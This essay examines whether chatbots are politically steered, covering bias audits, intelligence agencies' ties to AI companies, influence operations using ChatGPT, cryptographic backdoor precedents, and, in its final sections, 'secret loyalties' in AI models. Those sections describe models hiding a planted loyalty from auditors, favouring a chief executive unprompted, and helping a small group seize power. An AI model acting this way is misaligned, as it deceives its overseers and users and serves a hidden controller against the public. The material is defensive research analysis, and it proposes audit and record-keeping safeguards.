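Outside campaigners therefore reached a frontier model by publishing voter guides, but someone at xAI still decided how Grok searches. Parikh's team found that a request to Grok's developer interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens (word pieces), or perhaps 900 words, that users could neither see nor remove. This hidden text could be political instructions or just technical directions for using the search tool. Musk had given Republicans more than $445 million, which suggests a motive for political instructions. But the team had no earlier version of the text for comparison, so the finding is weaker evidence of steering than the 2025 prompt tests. Similarly, GPT's preference for Democrats doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

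A study from Japan suggests another reason to be careful about inferring owners' motives from a model's answers. Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and asked which of eleven parties each voter should choose. According to Stanford APARC, letting a model search X pushed its recommendations to the left, the opposite of what people familiar with American politics would expect. Some models also treated the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper as ordinary news. A search tool can evidently favour whichever side publishes the most accessible material, even if its owner has no interest in that country's politics.

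Real users seem to get much milder answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states, who put the same election questions to their own accounts in the four days to 3 November. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. A company trying to convert users to one party would want its answers to the other party's supporters to move in the opposite direction.

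### Do models share their creators' ideology?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for political leanings in 19 models by asking them to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then judged how the writer of each description felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. This avoids asking a model directly for its opinions, which produces unstable answers.

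They found large differences between regions. For instance, American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

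The American results support the paper's title less well than they first appear to. Buyl and colleagues tested Grok 1.5, which came out before the 2025 changes to its prompt, and found that it resembled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Musk started xAI because he thought OpenAI's models were too progressive, so he can hardly share an ideology with both companies. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not try to identify what caused the differences.

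Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared how a model's country of origin and the language of the prompt affect the political stances in its writing. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and stories about 60 political issues, in both English and Chinese, and an AI judge classified the stance of each text. Overall, language made slightly more difference than origin (0.066 against 0.056 on a measure of how far two sets of stances diverge). Language mattered most on Chinese issues, while origin mattered more on American ones.

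When prompted in English, 34% of DeepSeek's texts about Chinese issues were mostly or wholly critical, compared with 33% of GPT-4o-mini's. When prompted in Chinese, the figures fell to 15% and 18%. A company that wanted to promote its own views would have little reason to vary them by the user's language. A model's country of origin mattered much more in the audits of Chinese censorship, which covered more sensitive subjects.

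### The same models on a questionnaire and a ballot

Earlier studies mostly found that models lean left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, shows that this finding depends on the test. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, based on the government's summaries.

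On the questionnaire, the models leaned centre-left, agreeing with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party, Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. One possible reason is that models endorse progressive principles but are wary of specific changes, and left-wing parties back change more often. Grok voted yes only 3 times in 48, and it rejected conservative proposals as often as progressive ones. Only eight models gave enough answers for the referendum comparison, and they had to reply with a single word, so the exact percentages matter less than the shift towards Die Mitte.

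The questionnaire also showed that the models had similar politics. Leading models from different families agreed with each other 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference. This doesn't refute Buyl and colleagues' findings, because a Chinese developer has reasons to care how its model describes a Hong Kong dissident but not how it answers a question about a Swiss minimum wage.

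The company Vetto used its own benchmark to test whether models stayed neutral in long election conversations while a simulated user kept pushing them. Grok 4.3 scored 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. A few months later, a newer version of Grok picked Republicans in Convovo's test. Both results could be accurate, since resisting pressure from a user and choosing balanced sources are different skills.

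### Common training or a common agenda

If dozens of models from five countries share a mild progressive lean, it is unlikely that their owners all secretly planned it. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined in 2025. Barmettler thinks post-training is the more likely cause, because other researchers have found that base models start near the centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Developers everywhere reward models for being helpful and harmless, and the people who rate answers may favour cautious, inclusive language.

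Developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models, a technique called distillation. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. This could help explain why Grok chose only Democrats the few times it answered without search, and why Musk has had to correct it so often.

None of this rules out intent. But a group of engineers with similar politics could produce a common lean without discussing it, by approving answers that seemed reasonable to them. Their model's answers would look the same if the lean were deliberate. The same is true of the national bias that Bladon and Bent traced to post-training. To show intent, researchers need a document, a witness or a change that follows a decision.

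Repeated audits can at least detect the changes. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues and recorded the refusals. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel. The following month GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing them. OpenAI had announced neither change. The timing hints at a deliberate policy, but without a statement from the company, outsiders can't tell a new policy from a side effect of an update.

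### Published values as an agenda and as a limit

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to serve people across political divides, much as a judge or civil servant would. Claude should use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but still state plainly what the evidence shows. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions fairly.

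Critics can reasonably call these documents disclosed agendas. Someone has to decide which questions are contested, which sources are reliable and which terms are neutral, and political disagreements often begin with these decisions. A believer who thinks that God's law settles a moral question may see a balanced survey of opinions on it as secular. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural idea, and they would rather have many models with different leanings than force all of them to be neutral. Anthropic's constitution also contains ideas that most people have never considered, such as the possibility that Claude has interests of its own.

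The opposing argument is that the documents restrict the people who wrote them. The constitution tells Claude not to give Anthropic's interests special weight when it informs or advises people, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. An executive who wanted Claude to promote a political party would have to rewrite a public text or violate it secretly and risk a leak.

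Both arguments are right, but the limits work only if someone can check them. xAI's published prompts did not stop Musk from changing Grok, but they helped outsiders reconstruct what had changed. Grok's record may therefore look worse than other models' partly because it is easier to study.

The companies' own neutrality tests are a weaker check. Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic reported a score of 94% for even-handedness. The test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays defending each American party's health policy, and checks whether it helps equally well with both. Grok 4 scored 96% on it, a few months after the July 2025 prompt changes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias. Each company chose what to count as bias, and a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favor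 one of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude how to vote. Claude at first refused to tell her, but it found progressive groups' recommendations when she asked for those instead, which is even-handed if it would do the same for a conservative.

### One standard for three accusations

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers, with the possible exception of Musk, of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objects that Musk is the one who has been caught doing it. Accusations of progressive, conservative and effective altruist influence all need the same kinds of evidence: that someone could change the answers, that they had a reason to, and that the answers changed in a way other causes don't explain.

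The Gemini images meet this standard as evidence of progressive influence, because Google admitted that it had tuned them towards diversity. The mild left-wing lean of many chatbots does not, since it also appears in Chinese models and depends on the test. GPT's choice of Democrats in Convovo's test is striking and still unexplained. A record of how OpenAI's raters judged political answers would help explain it.

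The evidence for conservative influence is strongest for xAI in the summer of 2025, when Musk announced changes, the company made them, and a test linked the new prompts to the new answers. The evidence is weaker for Grok in 2026. OpenAI announced that it would emphasize "intellectual freedom" more in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, and Dai and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 did. But GPT-5 refused less on almost every topic, including ones that matter to the left, so this looks more like a general loosening than a conservative slant.

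Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider advanced AI a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement suspect that it steers Anthropic. The movement has access, since Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, used to work at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Effective altruists also have a motive, and the constitution openly reflects their worry about dangerous AI. But evidence from Claude's answers is missing. No one appears to have published an audit that asks several models which charities to support, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and checks whether Claude is closer to the movement's views than models from companies without such ties.

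## Intelligence agencies: what is documented and what is suspected

People who suspect intelligence agencies of steering chatbots usually point to who works at AI companies and who pays those companies. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) until that February. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products.

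A warning like Snowden's could mean any of four things:

- Agencies use AI models in their own work.
- Agencies can obtain people's conversations with chatbots.
- Agencies run influence campaigns with the help of chatbots.
- Agencies change what public chatbots tell everyone else.

Only the last of these is covert steering. An agency can buy a model, read its users' messages or write propaganda with it without changing the answers other people get.

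### Agencies as customers

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including military intelligence. Tools based on these prototypes now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

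Some agencies get versions of AI models that the public cannot use. Claude Gov can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information and are better at languages that matter to national security.

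*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is still unclear what the two sides signed, but the document shows that the Pentagon wanted a military version of OpenAI's models that does what its users ask.

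The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). He did not name any companies or confirm that the NSA had used an unreleased model. The agency wants the models partly to speed up analysis that now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

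Officials also see some models before the public does. Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department access for testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the June 2026 executive order lets developers consult the government about a model still in development. An official could use these contacts to quietly ask a developer to change a model's answers, but the published records contain no such request.

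### What contracts and board seats show

A contract shows that an agency wants a capable model, and it gives the supplier a reason to keep the agency happy. That reason may not be very strong, since a contract of this size is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. The special versions also weaken the case that agencies steer the public model, because an agency with its own model that refuses less doesn't need to change the public one to get its work done.

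Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, gives intelligence agencies a contact on OpenAI's board. He could question managers, pass on a request, and vote on who runs the company. OpenAI said it chose him for his cybersecurity experience, and he joined the board's safety and security committee. But as a director he doesn't write system prompts or choose training data, and he wouldn't necessarily act for his former employer.

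Nakasone's appointment is weak evidence of secret cooperation with the NSA, because any company that foreign hackers want to steal from has a good reason to recruit someone like him. Nobody has produced a message from him asking staff to change a model's answer, which would be strong evidence.

### Obtaining users' conversations

American agencies can legally obtain chatbot users' data in several ways. With a warrant, investigators can require a company to hand over stored messages. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse case. The FBI can also use national security letters to demand account details, but not messages, and can forbid the company to tell the user.

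Congress wrote Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person, and order American companies to help. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help. A chatbot developer probably falls within that range, although no order naming one appears to be public.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, so Chinese agencies could presumably get it.

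Intelligence agencies' powers are well documented, but how often they use them on chatbots is not. American companies that publish the number of secret national security orders they receive must give it as a wide range, such as 0 to 249. Readers can't tell whether a company received no orders or 200, and even an exact number would not show what the agencies learned.

None of these powers lets an agency rewrite a model's answers. An order to hand over data leaves the model as it was.

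### Influence campaigns that use ChatGPT

OpenAI regularly bans accounts it links to covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes one such campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. They recruited local staff, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a clip in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny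 it.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered news sites articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but few people seem to have noticed them.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). These ratings cover each campaign as a whole, and how much ChatGPT contributed is uncertain. OpenAI thought both looked much like older operations, with AI making some of the work easier.

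An earlier Russian campaign had less success. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, but its posts reached few people.

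It is uncertain whether intelligence agencies ran these campaigns. OpenAI didn't attribute either of the October campaigns to an agency, and it thought the Iranian one resembled a commercial operation for hire. The Russian operators showed a strong interest in Politology, a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organizations. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken over Prigozhin's influence network (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). An SVR connection is therefore plausible, but nobody has confirmed the operators' link to Politology or the SVR's takeover of the network.

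OpenAI can also catch only people who use its own products, so an agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in these reports. America's rivals are not the only ones that run such campaigns. In 2022 Meta removed fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the American military.

All these operators were ordinary customers, who got into ChatGPT from banned countries through VPNs and had no control over other users' answers.

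### No documented case of altered public answers

There appears to be no public evidence that an intelligence agency has secretly changed a frontier model's answers to the public. Three cases come fairly close, but each lacks something essential.

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and has domestic intelligence duties, helped make the country's chatbot rules. But those rules are public, and a state that can give orders has less need for covert operations at home.

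The Pentagon tried to change a model's behaviour by requesting fewer refusals, and the request stayed hidden until a lawsuit. But the request concerned a version for military users.

The Russian case comes closest to covert influence on the answers chatbots give the public. Demos found that chatbots sometimes support claims from Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice. If the SVR did take over his network, and the foundation with it, an intelligence service is getting its claims into chatbots' answers by publishing web pages, without any access to the models.

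### Three precedents from cryptography

Agencies have secretly interfered with commercial technology before. The best-documented cases involve cryptography, the techniques that keep messages secret.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. The agencies had it sell weakened machines to many of its customers so they could read those governments' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The primary source is the CIA's classified history of the operation, which the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in February 2020.

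Very few of Crypto AG's employees knew who owned it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. He later shared his suspicions with reporters. Some governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon began buying again, according to the CIA history.

The second case, Dual_EC, was a standard method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. The NSA and the American standards agency NIST released it in 2005 and 2006 with very little explanation, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recounts. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that its design made a backdoor possible, meaning a hidden weakness that only its maker can use.

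The method relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where a point can be multiplied by a number but the multiplication is extremely hard to undo. At each step, the generator takes a secret number r, outputs most of r × Q, and uses r × P to set its next internal state. Suppose whoever chose the points set P = e × Q and kept e secret. They can see all but 16 bits of r × Q in the output, and can guess the missing bits in about 65,000 tries. Multiplying r × Q by e then gives them r × P, which lets them predict every later "random" number.

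The researchers had shown only that someone could have kept e. The main evidence against the NSA came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents that Snowden had leaked. The documents described a secret programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence its standards. NIST reopened the standard and then dropped Dual_EC. Nobody has published e, so the proof is incomplete, but most cryptographers accept that the NSA planted the weakness.

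The third case looked much like the second. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that became very widely used. A standard procedure had produced each curve by scrambling a 20-byte string called a "seed". The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Critics suspected that it had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness that only it knew about. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relates the innocent explanation that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made the seeds from a sentence he later forgot.

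In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the solution reproduced the seeds with his own program. The seed for the popular P-256 curve was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. Anthropic does business with the American government, but anyone can check the result by repeating the calculation.

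The discovery makes a backdoor very unlikely. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of them as a starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from. The best-known theory of how it could have rigged the curves required about 2⁷⁰ seeds, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda still can't explain why about half the suitable candidates went unpublished, but his estimate allows for that.

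| Case | In use from | Decisive evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970, under its secret owners | 2020, the CIA's internal history | Two agencies owned the company and weakened its machines |
| Dual_EC | 2005–2006 | 2013, leaked NSA documents | The NSA very probably planted a backdoor |
| Curve seeds | 2000 | 2026, a reconstruction of the seeds | The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator |

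Crypto AG and Dual_EC make it reasonable to suspect that an agency would tamper with a product used worldwide, but the curve seeds show that such a suspicion can be badly wrong. The NSA supplied unexplained numbers for both Dual_EC and the curves, and people who treated this as proof of a backdoor were right about Dual_EC and wrong about the curves. The innocent story about the sentence was wrong too. When an official can't account for something, the reason may only be that people forgot what they did and lost their records.

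### What silence can prove

There is no documented case of an intelligence agency steering a chatbot's answers in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is not long compared with the 50 years it took to expose the ownership of Crypto AG, or the seven or so for Dual_EC. Secrets may also last longer than these cases suggest, because operations that are still secret can't be counted.

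How strongly a lack of leaks counts against secret tampering depends mainly on how many people would have to keep the secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 10% chance that an agency has been altering a public chatbot for the past four years, and that each person who knows has a 1% chance per year of exposing it. If 50 people know, the secret has about a 13% chance of lasting four years, and the lack of leaks should lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.5%. If only five know, the secret has about an 82% chance of lasting, and the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

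The silence is therefore fairly good evidence against a large operation involving many of a company's engineers, and weak evidence against a small one. It never raises the probability above the original 10%. Secrecy can explain the lack of evidence, but that lack doesn't show, as people sometimes argue, that the agencies have hidden their work well.

A small operation is possible in principle, if xAI was right that single employees could rewrite Grok's system prompt, but users quickly noticed the rewrites. A change in post-training would be harder to spot, but it would probably involve more people and would have to survive later updates. Staff at AI developers are also willing to object in public, as some did when the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic.

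Besides leaks, audits provide some evidence, but they cannot establish whether an agency has influenced a model. An American agency might welcome the shift against China that Bladon and Bent found in Western models, but raters with common Western opinions could have produced it just as easily. An agency that wanted to stay hidden would benefit from strengthening a slant that already had an innocent explanation.

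### Altering answers or reading conversations

In the cases of Crypto AG and Dual_EC, the agencies changed the products to read people's messages, not to change their opinions. The CIA has also covertly tried to persuade people. It secretly funded the London magazine Encounter, which began in 1953, until the press exposed the funding in the 1960s. An agency with secret influence over an AI company would have to decide whether reading users' messages or changing their opinions was worth the risk.

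Conversations with a chatbot can reveal a great deal. The operators of the Russian campaign that OpenAI investigated had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports, and from these OpenAI learned about their pay scales and their decisions on whom to hire and fire. An agency that could read the chats of a foreign ministry or a weapons laboratory would expect to learn at least as much. It could also pick its targets, and they would see nothing unusual in the answers.

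The benefits of altering answers are harder to predict. The agency would have to shift many people's opinions slightly, without knowing whether it had succeeded, and people can get their opinions from many other sources. The altered answers would also give every user evidence of the tampering. Foreign governments could test the model, save its answers and compare them with those of rival models.

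The law makes the difference larger in the United States. Courts can approve orders that require a company to hand over users' data and keep quiet about it. But American law forbids covert action intended to influence domestic politics or public opinion. An agency might claim to target only foreigners, but Americans use the same chatbots and would get the same altered answers. A company that agreed to help alter answers would risk lawsuits and losing its foreign customers. It would also be hurt if people learned it had handed over data, but it could say it had obeyed a court order.

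For most purposes, an agency would gain more and risk less by reading conversations than by altering answers. Secret steering on a large scale is therefore unlikely, though agencies sometimes take foolish risks. Altering answers makes more sense when the change is rare and the benefit is specific. For example, an agency might want a model to suggest slightly insecure code to programmers at a foreign telephone company so that the agency could later read customers' messages. This would resemble Dual_EC more than propaganda, and ordinary users would never encounter it. The model would have to recognize its targets and behave normally with everyone else, which is one form of secret loyalty.

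## Whether a model could serve a hidden controller

A model that inserted insecure code for one foreign telephone company would have a narrow kind of secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term for any model that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors, users or other people it affects. This actor, called the principal, could be a government, a corporation or an executive at an AI company.

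Kwon and colleagues' own summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, describes two ways in which such loyalties differ. One is how broad a range of situations brings the loyalty out, and the other is how freely the model chooses what to do about it. An invented example, with an arms manufacturer as the principal, shows the combinations:

| | The model takes one fixed action | The model uses its own judgment |
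|---|---|---|
| **Only in one situation** | When it works for a certain ministry, it recommends the manufacturer's radar | When it works for that ministry, it does whatever would help the manufacturer |
| **In any situation** | Whenever the manufacturer comes up, it leaves out a bribery conviction | In every conversation, it looks for a chance to help the manufacturer |

The model in the bottom right corner would be the most useful to a principal who can't predict what will happen. It would also have to be the most capable, and its behaviour would give other people more to notice.

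### Open partisans, accidental favourites and schemers

Magisterium AI is openly loyal to Catholic teaching. People can avoid or criticize a chatbot like this, and Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with open loyalties.

A broad political slant is also fairly easy to find, even if nobody has disclosed it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider it the least worrying kind of tampering because an evaluator can reveal it by asking enough political questions. The audits of Chinese models support this.

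Models can also come to favour someone by accident, as Grok may have done when it looked up Elon Musk's opinions. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a similar effect in eight frontier models that recommended investments for a fictional company in 5,757 trials. The recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the chief executive the models reported to, although nobody had told the models to favour that person. Nobody planted this bias, so it isn't a secret loyalty. But if accidental favouritism is common, an executive whose company's model turned out to be loyal to them could plausibly call the loyalty accidental, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out.

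AI safety researchers have worried about scheming, in which a model develops goals that nobody intended and hides them, for longer than they have worried about secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model might behave in much the same way, but it would serve a person who can help it with money and authority. That person presumably wants to stay alive, which gives the model a reason to avoid the most destructive plans. The threat of prison could also deter the person, but it can't stop a training process from producing a bad goal by accident.

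### How a loyal model could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, co-wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he explains that people who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. American soldiers, for instance, would probably refuse to help a president overthrow the Constitution. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would have the chance to refuse.

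A president might not need a secret loyalty for this, because the head of state could openly order military systems that obey the head of state. A company or a foreign government would have to hide what it was doing. For either of them to succeed, five things must be true:

1. Someone who wants power can change how a frontier model is trained.
2. The loyalty survives the rest of the training and later updates.
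3. Nobody else notices it.
4. Governments, armies or AI companies trust the model with important work.
5. The model acts competently for its principal when the chance comes.

Kwon describes the worst case in an earlier post, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. In that scenario, secretly loyal systems take over AI research, make sure the models they build share the loyalty, and eventually seize power for the principal.

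Moderate doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole plan. If each step had a 50% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones succeeded, the plan would work about 3% of the time. At 80% per step, it would work about a third of the time.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and state actors as the people most likely to give a model a hidden loyalty. Senior executives have access to the training systems, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. Governments may place agents inside the companies. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely source and insiders somewhat less likely, but they single out executives because executives can often override the controls that apply to everyone else.

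The main objection is that an executive would need help from staff, who might reveal the plan. Davidson expects that asking employees to keep quiet about a coup would backfire on a company. A foreign government might need fewer accomplices, but it would risk retaliation if caught. Both plans become easier as companies hand more of their research to AI systems, because fewer people have to know about the plan.

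Developers keep training frontier models after release, which could weaken or remove a secret loyalty. The model might also learn a different loyalty from the one intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to lean subtly towards North Korea's view of sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which people would notice. The post says this probably won't be much of an obstacle in practice.

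The hidden controller would also have to trust the model. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that an executive who can build a model that deceives everyone else should worry that it is deceiving the executive too. Davidson replied that the company could have far better tests than outsiders do. A cautious executive with a comfortable life might still decide against building such a model, but a ruthless one might accept a high risk of losing control.

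Researchers have built small demonstrations of models with secret loyalties, and Kwon and colleagues report that outside testing can miss them. But the loyalty would also have to stay hidden as testing improves. Davidson points out that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model, or go through the old training records.

Auditors also have a short list of possible controllers to check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 principals deserve close attention, or 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. The short list makes the search manageable, but the results won't be conclusive. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, checking a model with no secret loyalty against 25 names would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Checking it against 2,000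 names would produce about 100 false alarms.

Models are already trusted with important work. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, they serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

Using a chatbot is still far from giving it control of an army. Davidson expects military equipment to run on hundreds of specialized systems, and contractors would review the designs. The armed forces are already on guard against Chinese tampering. They can also buy from several developers, as the Pentagon did in 2025, and have one company's model check another's, since a loyalty planted in one company's model probably wouldn't exist in the others.

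That safeguard would fail if one company got far ahead of its rivals. It could also fail if the other companies' models didn't intervene. Davidson argues that a coup succeeds when everyone in the military comes to believe it already has, so it could be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. For the safeguard to work, the second supplier's model would need the authority to stop the first.

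The best objection at present is that models aren't capable enough to serve a hidden controller. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone. But they expected this to change soon, and models are already helping to develop their successors. The objection is therefore a reason to think there is still time to prepare, but it gives little support for expecting that the danger will never come.

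Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". It also covers coups in which a president gives orders openly, so it is not an estimate for secret loyalties alone.

A loyalty that only changed what a chatbot says about a company or a war would be much more feasible than one that helped carry out a coup. The model wouldn't have to control any weapons or plan anything, and an ordinary chatbot is competent enough to leave out a fact. This isn't evidence that anyone has secretly steered a model's answers. The closest example Kwon and colleagues offer from a deployed frontier model is Grok, and xAI may not have intended that behaviour.

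### Making a secret change hard to order

Anyone who plants a hidden loyalty has to change the model, and a company can make sure the change leaves a record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter and records of what data went into a model and where it came from. If a chatbot turned out to be strangely gentle with one politician, an investigator could look up who added the relevant data and who approved it. The risk of being investigated would also deter people with something to lose.

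The records would be more useful if no one could make a change alone. A company can require a second person's approval, and it can deny the team that shapes a model's character access to the tests another team will run on it. Kwon and colleagues want these limits to apply to executives too. The limits would slow some legitimate work, and a chief executive who sets the rules can usually suspend them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron's collapse as warnings about powerful, unaccountable executives.

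Publishing a model's instructions also helps, because an employee who is told to break a public rule on how the model treats politicians knows that something is wrong. But the employee needs somewhere to report the order, and the person who gave it may be the one who handles complaints. Whistleblower protection matters because the argument that a plot would fail depends heavily on staff exposing it. A law that let them go to a regulator without losing their jobs would give plotters more reason to fear leaks.

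### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access might be necessary. Outsiders had usually tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, but some of the worst problems could arise earlier, while the company was using the model internally.

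Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

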